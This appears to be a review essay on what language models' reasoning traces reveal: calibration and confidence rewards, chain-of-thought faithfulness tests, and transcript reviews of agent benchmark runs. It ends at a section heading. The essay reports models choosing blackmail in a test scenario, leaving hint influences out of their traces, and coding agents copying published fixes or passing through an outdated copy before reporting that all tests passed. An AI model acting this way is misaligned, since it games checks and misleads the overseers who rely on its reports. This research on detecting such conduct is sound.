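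*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a possible explanation for rising confidence in wrong answers. A model may commit to an answer early and then write text that fits it. As this text accumulates, the model becomes more confident, although the answer is no more likely to be right. The paper's formal argument assumes that the model never revises its first answer, but real models sometimes do.

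Their experiment doesn't support the idea that confidence drifts upwards. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, with four prompts asking for increasing amounts of reasoning. The reported expected calibration error was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy, so calibration was best with heavy reasoning.

Those ECE figures are also inconsistent with the paper's other results. If group *m* contains a share *w* of the answers, with accuracy *a* and average confidence *c*, then

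$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m |a_m - c_m| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_m w_m (a_m - c_m)\Big|$$

The right-hand side is the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so ECE can't be smaller than this gap when both come from the same answers. But without reasoning, the paper reports a gap of 0.493 and an ECE of 0.044. Adding the reported gaps to the reported accuracies shows that average confidence stayed between 95% and 99% in all four conditions, while accuracy ranged from 46% to 74%. Reasoning seems to have made the model right more often, but this is uncertain because only 42% of the study's responses were usable, and a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure.

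### What might explain the conflict

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues varied how long a reasoning model worked. Yoon and colleagues also extended reasoning models' traces by adding "Wait," to the end, which didn't reliably improve calibration. So a model may benefit from considering alternatives once without benefiting from a longer search. That can't explain the climate results, though, where overconfidence grew when models went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens of it.

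The type of task seems to explain more. A model can sometimes derive the answer to a science question, so reasoning gives it new grounds for confidence. It can't derive an obscure fact it never learned, so more reasoning may only produce more arguments for a guess. This fits the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA. But Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions even where accuracy didn't improve. Their questions were easier than SimpleQA's, and a model that half remembers a topic may be able to test its memory, which a model with no knowledge of the topic can't do. To check this explanation, researchers would need to run the same models with the same reasoning budgets on both easy and obscure facts.

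Model size is a weaker explanation. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size, which might suggest that reasoning hurts only small models. But reasoning helped the small Qwen model somewhat, and Mei and colleagues observed overconfidence in large companies' commercial models. The Llama experiment is too unreliable to support or weaken this explanation.

There is also no particular length at which traces start to do harm. In the climate task, accuracy was worst at 768 tokens and recovered with much larger budgets. On GPQA, the highest setting gave the best calibration.

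A model's ECE can improve even if the model gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. If a model states 90% for every answer, raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% lowers its ECE from 0.30 to 0.20, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. Mei and colleagues found that ECE closely tracked accuracy for most of their models, as one would expect from models that nearly always state high confidence. They didn't report AUROC, so their results can't show whether deeper reasoning helped the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues did report it, which makes their evidence stronger on this point.

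There is fairly good evidence that exploratory reasoning helps a model judge its answers, at least for models of this size on moderately familiar questions. There is much less reason to think that a longer trace from the same model deserves more trust, especially when the question depends on a fact the model may not know.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

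$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is −*q*². The expected reward is therefore

$$p\,[1 - (1 - q)^2] - (1 - p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last term subtracts an amount that is never negative, so the model's expected reward is highest when that amount is zero, which happens when *q* = *p*. The expected reward for that answer is then *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honesty.

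For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The correctness term is necessary because, if the reward were only the negative squared error, the model could earn the maximum reward of zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. Adding the correctness term raises that average to 0.36 and leaves the reward for the deliberately wrong answer at zero.

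Not every penalty for miscalibration works in this way. Logarithmic loss, another common choice, also encourages honest confidence when the answer is fixed. But if it replaced the squared error here, an honest 60% answer would earn

$$0.6 + 0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

and the model would do better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty has to be bounded for the argument to hold. The squared error is, because it can never exceed 1.

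The researchers tested the reward on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also compared models with and without an instruction to analyse their uncertainty before stating a confidence figure.

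| Training reward | Analyses its uncertainty? | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With the confidence term | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With the confidence term | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the new reward, accuracy was slightly lower on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%) and slightly higher on the other datasets. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis. Training is therefore more likely to give developers a reliable percentage than a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its confidence. These results don't show that the rest of the trace is irrelevant, since every model in the comparison reasoned about the question itself.

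ECE can also mislead when a model is trained for correctness alone. On HotpotQA, this training lowered the model's ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so a developer could not use the model's confidence to identify wrong answers. On the six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

This is hard to reconcile with the good calibration that Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models. The results may differ because the model trained only for correctness wrote short traces, averaging 92 tokens on HotpotQA, and so could explore few alternatives.

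When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. But the second language model, trained to judge solutions, was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The calibrated model matched this judge only after the researchers first trained it on 500 solutions with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This extra step lowered the calibrated model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

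Better-calibrated confidence also helps a developer combine several answers. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by its stated confidence and got higher average accuracy than with an ordinary majority vote. They also checked whether the confidence figures for different answers to the same question were consistent. If a model answers 86 with 70% confidence in one run and 76 with 60% confidence in another, at least one figure must be too high, because the two answers can't both be right. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidence in competing answers added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar datasets the total was often higher, but it exceeded 100% by less than for the model trained only for correctness.

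Jenane and colleagues give another reason to test calibration on new tasks. They kept a Qwen model's answers fixed and trained it to state its uncertainty, using squared error as the only reward. ECE on factual questions fell to 0.157, but on school mathematics it was 0.333, no better than the untrained model's 0.322. When they instead trained the model to match the rescaled spread of its sampled answers, ECE was 0.072 on factual questions and 0.032 on mathematics. After training, the model can estimate its uncertainty in a single run, without repeated sampling. But if it makes the same mistake in every sample, this method trains it to be confident in a wrong answer. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset outside its training.

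### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues used a method called CALIBER to train models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The target for confidence before reasoning is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that succeed. The target after reasoning is 100% if that attempt's answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. The model also earns a reward for answering correctly.

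The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. For the smaller model, ECE after reasoning was 0.028, compared with 0.211 for training on correctness alone and 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence figure. Its AUROC after reasoning was 0.81, also the best result of any method. The researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

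For the larger model, the methods' results were much closer. CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, while the reward from Damani and colleagues gave an ECE of 0.029 and a slightly higher AUROC. A method that asked for confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51, which suggests that the model stated roughly the same confidence for every problem.

To test whether matching the targets to the two positions mattered, Finlay and colleagues trained other models with the targets swapped. On the mathematics problems, swapping made the smaller model's ECE slightly better and the larger model's clearly worse. On each of three question sets unlike the training problems, both models had a lower ECE with matched targets. The larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.025 with matched targets and 0.143 with swapped ones.

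Calibration was still poor on the hardest factual questions. The smaller model got only 5% of SimpleQA right, with an ECE of 0.296. That was far better than the 0.789 from training on correctness alone, but a developer who relied on its stated confidence would still trust its answers much too often.

After the smaller model reasoned about the unfamiliar questions, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 when its answer was wrong. This suggests the reasoning gave the model some information about whether it was right, but the changes were small, and most of the confidence it expressed was already there before it reasoned. Developers could use sharp drops in confidence to decide which traces to read first, though the averages don't show how many errors this would catch.

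## Intervention experiments: whether the answer depends on the written steps

A developer who blames a wrong answer on a missing carry in the trace assumes that the written steps helped produce that answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written steps cause its answer by changing either the steps or the question and checking whether the answer changes. When they change the question, they add a hint and also check whether the steps mention it.

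### Changing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces were short, averaging four sentences. The researchers changed them in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model write the rest of the trace again.
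- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, and again let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67%, so its answer had depended on the step they changed.

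The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns show how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Different answer after cutting the trace | Different answer after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
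| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its steps in algebra but hardly at all on easy science questions, which it could answer without them. Accuracy is a poor guide to this reliance. On the logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting the trace changed about a quarter of the answers. The steps must have corrected some wrong answers and made about as many right answers wrong.

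Rewording the reasoning traces barely affected accuracy, and using dots in place of written steps didn't improve it. This suggests that the model benefited from the content of the steps rather than from a code hidden in their wording or from the extra computation.

Larger models tended to rely less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. The rates are out of date, but the pattern fits the theory that a model depends less on written steps when it can do the task without them.

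An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Some of the inserted "mistakes" also weren't plausible errors, although Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% were. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so passing these tests doesn't prove that a trace is faithful.

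Cutting a trace at least avoids putting unnatural text into it. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of a cut as the fall in the log-probability of the answer:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer and *r₁* to *rₙ* are the steps. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 when the trace stops before step 4, the score for step 4 is ln 3, or about 1.1. But stopping there also removes every later step, so the score can't show which of the removed steps mattered.

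### Measuring the influence of one sentence

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so a developer needs to know which sentences to look at. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, using one right and one wrong solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

The researchers first stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, 100 times per sentence. Calculations had the most influence by this measure. But the measure can underrate a plan that leads to the decisive calculation twenty sentences later, because a model forced to answer right after the plan hasn't done that calculation yet.

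They then let the model continue to the end, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they used only the runs in which the model had written a sentence with a different meaning. The influence of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of answers:

$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

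Suppose 80% of runs with the sentence end in the right answer and 20% in one wrong answer, while runs without it split evenly between the two. Then *D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence with no influence would score zero. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations or recalled facts.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. A developer who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error, because the multiplication is correct.

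Rerunning long traces hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead fits a causal model to the effects of interventions to estimate how much each part of a trace depended on earlier parts.

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning trace may not remove its content, because the model can write the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept rerunning the model until the content stayed out of the trace. They tested four open-weight reasoning models in a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair.

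Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the model's motive. These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. A developer who trusted the stated motive would probably have tried to fix the wrong thing.

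The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had little effect. When they reran the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. A handwritten edit that doesn't change the outcome is therefore weak evidence that a step doesn't matter. The unchanged answers in Lanham and colleagues' experiment are also somewhat weaker evidence for this reason, because a different model wrote the inserted mistakes.

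Many of these experiments are also of limited use for debugging because they test only traces that led to the right answer, while developers mostly need to debug traces that led to a wrong one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this restriction when it corrupts steps, and describes it as standard practice.

### Adding a hint to the question

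Researchers plant a known influence in the question to test for influences that a model leaves out of its trace, since altering the trace can't expose them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose whatever was in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

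Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

Interpreting these figures requires knowing the counting rules, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) sets out its own in detail. Suppose the question is 29 + 57, the options are 76, 86 and 96, and the model chooses 86. The researchers pick one of the other options at random, say 76, and ask again with the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 76" before the question.

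| New answer | What the new trace contains | How the run counts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 or 96 | Anything | Left out |
| 76 | "The professor thinks it's 76, and I trust that" | Faithful |
| 76 | "9 + 7 = 16, write 6; 2 + 5 = 7" | Unfaithful |

The score covers only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. If it switches on 40 out of 100 questions and its trace acknowledges the hint in 10 of those, it scores 25%.

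A developer who saw only the last trace in the table would attribute the error to a missing carry. More training on carrying might not help, because the model dropped the carry only when the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

An answer can also change by chance between two runs, so Macar and colleagues asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept only questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points.

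The scores also depend on the experiment. Barez and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time in a study by Chua and Evans (2025), compared with 39% in Chen's study. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a specialised reasoning model, mentioned them only 7% of the time, so reasoning training seems to help.

### What a missing mention shows

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace should not count as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it includes everything relevant that influenced the answer. By this definition, a trace that accurately records the model missing a carry would be unfaithful, because its reasoning is unsound.

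They argue that a network does many things in parallel, while a text can follow only one line of reasoning. In one study they cite, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding column by column and carrying the 1. But it gave this description after answering, so the case is better evidence of how models explain their answers than of how they use the traces they write beforehand.

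In another of their examples, which is closer to debugging, a trace may give the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, a few lines later without comment. The model has corrected the error outside the written text, so a developer who blamed the 16 for a later failure would be wrong.

Barez and colleagues accept that traces help people check and debug a model's work, and that a trace can be useful without matching every internal computation. They also accept that much of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from small models.

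METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found traces more useful than the hint studies suggest. It gave models clues to questions that they could not otherwise answer. Some clues required reasoning to use. For example, "twice 43" requires a calculation, while "86" doesn't. According to METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report*, when a model needed to reason about a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. The web address of METR's write-up contains the phrase "highly informative despite unfaithfulness", so METR isn't claiming that traces are complete. The finding doesn't cover clues that a model can use without writing anything down.

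Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test. They argue that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, in which case the trace is incomplete but still contributes to the answer. They repeated the test on three small open-weight models, and it classed at least 80% of the counted traces as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to those traces. In one, they replaced the trace with dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the other, they trained the model to unlearn individual steps and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For the smallest Llama model, it did for at least half of the traces they could test.

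They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let *x* be the question, *x_h* the question with the hint, *c* the original trace, *c_h* the trace written after the hint, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the model gives 76 a probability of 5% with the original question and trace. Adding the professor's opinion but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 15%, so the direct effect is 10 percentage points. Removing the opinion but using the trace with the missing carry raises it from 5% to 65%, so the indirect effect is 60 points.

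For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every question set, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in the prompt's metadata. One larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with metadata hints, meaning its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

Some of the indirect effect could come from the end of the trace, because models usually state their answer there and could copy it. Macar and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't explain the whole effect. They took 40 traces that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint from the question, and gave the model increasingly long openings of each trace. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. The model also wrote "Wait"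 30% less often when it had a hint. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to stop and check.

A third argument from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* runs would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma model with the professor hint, this was close to 90% at *k* = 16. They take the increase with *k* as a sign that models often leave the hint out for lack of space. But this chance can't fall as *k* grows, and it rises for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If every run had a 13% chance of mentioning it, sixteen runs would give

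$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A developer reading one trace would still usually see no mention.

Zaman and Srivastava concede that some traces are unfaithful and that the language model they used to detect mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't resolve the doubt about their result from repeated runs, because every extra run adds another chance of a false detection.

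Each side is right about a different question. An unmentioned hint doesn't show that the written steps were irrelevant, and there is good evidence that such steps often help produce the answer. But a developer who wants to know why the model dropped the carry needs to know about the professor, whom the trace doesn't mention.

### Evidence on current models

The hint test becomes harder to use as models get better at ignoring hints. The LessWrong post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on ...* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in its prompts much less than earlier models, and in some settings almost never. Anthropic said this made its tests less informative. If a model switches to the hinted answer on only two questions in a hundred, its score depends on two traces. Judging by its title, however, the post argues that these tests still mostly work.

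Davies and Bearman reviewed what developers disclose about newer models. In its latest reports, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

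OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its trace. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for trace length. This ability removes one reason to expect that a trace shows how the model got its answer, although a model that can reshape its trace won't necessarily do so.

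Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because each catches a different failure. Hints can reveal reasoning that a model made up to justify an answer. Altering or removing steps can show that the answer never depended on them. Rewording can expose information hidden in the choice of words.

The experiments on single sentences all used open-weight models, so there is little public evidence about how much individual steps affect the answer in the most capable systems.

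### Confirming a diagnosis

A developer is most likely to find a bug in the trace when the task needs several steps and the mistake is in one of them. The simplest example is a wrong calculation. A developer might also find a misread question, because the misreading affects the model's plan and, through it, the rest of the trace.

In mathematics, a trace can reveal a shortcut that it doesn't mention. Ferreira and colleagues trained small models to rely on hints that gave the correct answer. The models' answers sometimes didn't follow from their written equations, and a monitor could use this mismatch to detect the hint's influence. Traces on commonsense questions were less revealing, since many explanations can support the same answer.

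Traces are least reliable for shortcuts and biases that the model can act on without any written steps. Macar and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, using the same CV under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. They note that models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. In any one trace, the model might reject a candidate as overqualified, which sounds like an ordinary reason. The researchers detected the names' influence only by comparing hundreds of traces and counting how often each kind of reason appeared.

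If a developer can edit the raw trace, they can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspect step and rerunning the model. For the missing carry, the test could go as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the faulty step, delete the rest, and let the model continue 20 times. Count the wrong answers.
2. Replace the faulty step with "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1" and let the model continue another 20 times.
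3. Check whether the error comes back later in any of the new traces.
4. Restore the original question, remove anything in it that might have influenced the model, and generate complete new traces.

If the model answers wrongly in 18 of 20 runs with the faulty step and 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the missing carry very probably affected the answer. If it still answers wrongly in 17 runs after the correction, something else may be causing the error, but the model may also have ignored an edit that didn't fit its own way of writing. To check for this, the developer can rerun the model from just before the step until it writes a correct version itself, and let it continue from there. With so few runs, a small difference such as 12 failures against 9 could easily be chance.

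The correction should change as little as possible. Writing "29 + 57 = 86" into the trace would probably fix the answer whatever had caused the mistake, so it wouldn't confirm the suspected cause.

The fourth step is necessary because something else can cause the error in the model's reasoning. In the professor example, correcting the carry would fix the answer, and the developer might stop there. But the developer would have to remove the professor's opinion to see that the model carries correctly without it.

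Developers who receive only a summary of the trace can't do the first three steps. They can still change the question and compare the answers over many runs. This tests what influenced the model, but it doesn't identify which written step went wrong.

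## Records from development and testing: what reading traces has uncovered

Rerunning a model from a suspect step can show what caused one wrong answer. A developer who has run an agent on hundreds of tasks must first find the runs worth rerunning. Scores are a poor guide, because a pass gained by cheating counts the same as a legitimate one. Developers therefore review transcripts, which include only the reasoning that the model's provider releases.

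The published reviews follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose which runs to read, such as every pass, every failure or every unusually high score.
2. Write a rubric that describes the behaviour to look for, precisely enough that two readers would usually agree.
3. Have a language model read each transcript and flag the ones that match.
4. Have people read the flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms.
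5. Repair whatever allowed the problem, which may be the task, the scoring program or the training reward.
6. Score the runs again, and run the agent afresh on any repaired task.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe the first four steps in detail. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and had GPT-5 review 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. They started with simple questions and refined them, usually into a decision tree in plain language. For web-browsing agents, the rubric for poor tool use required at least two consecutive failed attempts at the same action, with no change of approach.

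People then checked samples of the flagged runs and upheld 87% of the flags in a sample of 49, 94% in a sample of 36 and all of them in a sample of 31. Nobody measured how many problems GPT-5 had missed, because that would have meant reading long unflagged transcripts in full.

### Faults in the tests

The most serious fault Kapoor and colleagues found was in TAU-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. They had used an agent program from the benchmark's official repository that puts a few worked examples into the prompt. The review showed that the file of examples included tasks from the test itself. They discarded all the results from these runs, which had cost about $1,000.

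The leaked examples were in the prompt, so developers could have found them without the model's reasoning or actions. A search for overlap between the prompt and the test would also have found them, but nobody had thought to run one.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent received conflicting instructions for when it couldn't find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the agent program's were to return an answer and set a "success" field to false. Some models returned an explanation for abstaining, which the benchmark treated as an answer. This problem was visible from the final outputs alone.

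Agents on the benchmark also had instructions not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was enough. A blank answer looks the same whether the search failed or the model held back, so the model's written reasons helped distinguish the two cases.

Other failures came from the test environment. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged a problem such as a crashed browser in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Error messages are enough to find these problems. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and similarly concluded that many failures that look like the model's fault start elsewhere in the system.

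A crash in a failed run doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues point out that proving this would require saving the state of the agent and its environment at the failure, correcting the error and continuing from there. They couldn't afford to run this test on whole agents, but a developer can use it on a suspect step in a trace.

Some runs exposed a weakness in benchmark scoring, which may give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that does damage while attempting it. In the TAU-bench runs, Claude Opus 4.1 charged one customer $2,010 on a $1,000 budget and used the wrong payment method. A reader needs only the agent's last action and the customer's instructions to see the error.

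### Passes that the model did not earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 runs from five benchmarks, all of which had received full marks, and asked whether the agent had done the intended task. If it hadn't, they called the pass unearned. They counted an unearned pass as a violation only if there was also evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific way around the task, and that this had affected its grade or was meant to.

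A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as commands that read a software project's version history. A language model then read the run and labelled it. A second model argued against that label, looking for violations in runs the first had accepted and for weak evidence in runs it had rejected. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. This process changed 7.9% of the labels.

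To test the process, two researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 runs (87%), but most runs got the same label, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. They agreed on the full three-way label in 31 runs, and the models' label matched theirs in all 31. That is encouraging, but it excludes the eight harder runs, where the researchers disagreed. A perfect result on 31 runs is also consistent with an error rate of up to about 9%, since 0.91³¹ is roughly 0.05.

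The first model also had access to the result showing that the run had passed. Yeadon and colleagues found that such information makes readers more lenient towards flawed reasoning, so the review may have missed some unearned passes.

Most violations were on SWE-bench Pro, where the agent has to fix a problem in a real software project. The project's version history often contained the developers' later fix. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the history, found the fix, printed the finished file and submitted almost the same code. The commands and the submission prove the copying without any reasoning text. Luo and colleagues based their repairs on records of actions and observations rather than on the agent's explanations.

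An agent's written words were more useful for showing that it knew what it was doing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a change that broke a test. The test passed only when Python loaded an outdated copy of the software that lacked the change. Judged by its actions alone, the agent could have made an honest mistake. But it had written that its change caused the failure, and that the tests passed with the other copy, so "we're good". It then reported that all tests had passed.

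Grader errors caused some unearned passes. One agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the task's grading criteria required an existing one. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the agent had exploited anything. Fixing this kind of error requires a better grader, and a reviewer can spot it from the file name alone.

The review changes how some models compare on SWE-bench Pro. The last column below subtracts all unearned passes from the published totals.

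| Model | Tasks | Passed | Passed legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 92 (88%) |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a much lower raw score than its predecessor but more than twice as many legitimate passes. The last column probably understates what Fable 5 can do, because it might have been able to write the fixes it copied. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is suspicious because the older GPT-5.1 Codex also passed all 104 tasks. The sample may therefore favour tasks that OpenAI's earlier models could pass.

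The violation rate rose before it fell. On tasks that all the compared models from a company passed, it rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the two newest models, it was 11% and zero. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the newest models are more honest, because they didn't give every model the same access to version histories and the internet, where models could find answers to copy.

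They also cite a review by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Without knowing which runs had passed, the reviewer examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the agent had looked up the published fix in 57% of them and searched the version history in 9%.

### Repairing a task

Blocking the command an agent used to find an answer may not stop agents from finding it another way. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues cut off access to the fix in the version history. When they replayed the original run, the old command failed, so the block seemed to have worked. But in one of seven fresh attempts, an agent read a copy of the hidden test elsewhere on the system. After they deleted the copy, no agent reached it in new attempts, and one passed legitimately.

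A repair also has to leave the task solvable. In another benchmark, three models downloaded a published description of a robot they were supposed to reconstruct from its parts. They found it in different places, so the researchers blocked internet access instead of individual addresses. Each model then tried three times, and only Fable 5 passed, on one of its attempts. Reading the new transcripts showed that this pass was legitimate, so the task could still be solved.

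Luo and colleagues tested only three repairs, and a few fresh attempts can't prove that the model is unable to reach an answer. But the first of these two cases is a clear reason to keep the last step of the procedure, since anyone relying on the replay alone would have approved a faulty repair.

### When neither reasoning nor actions are enough

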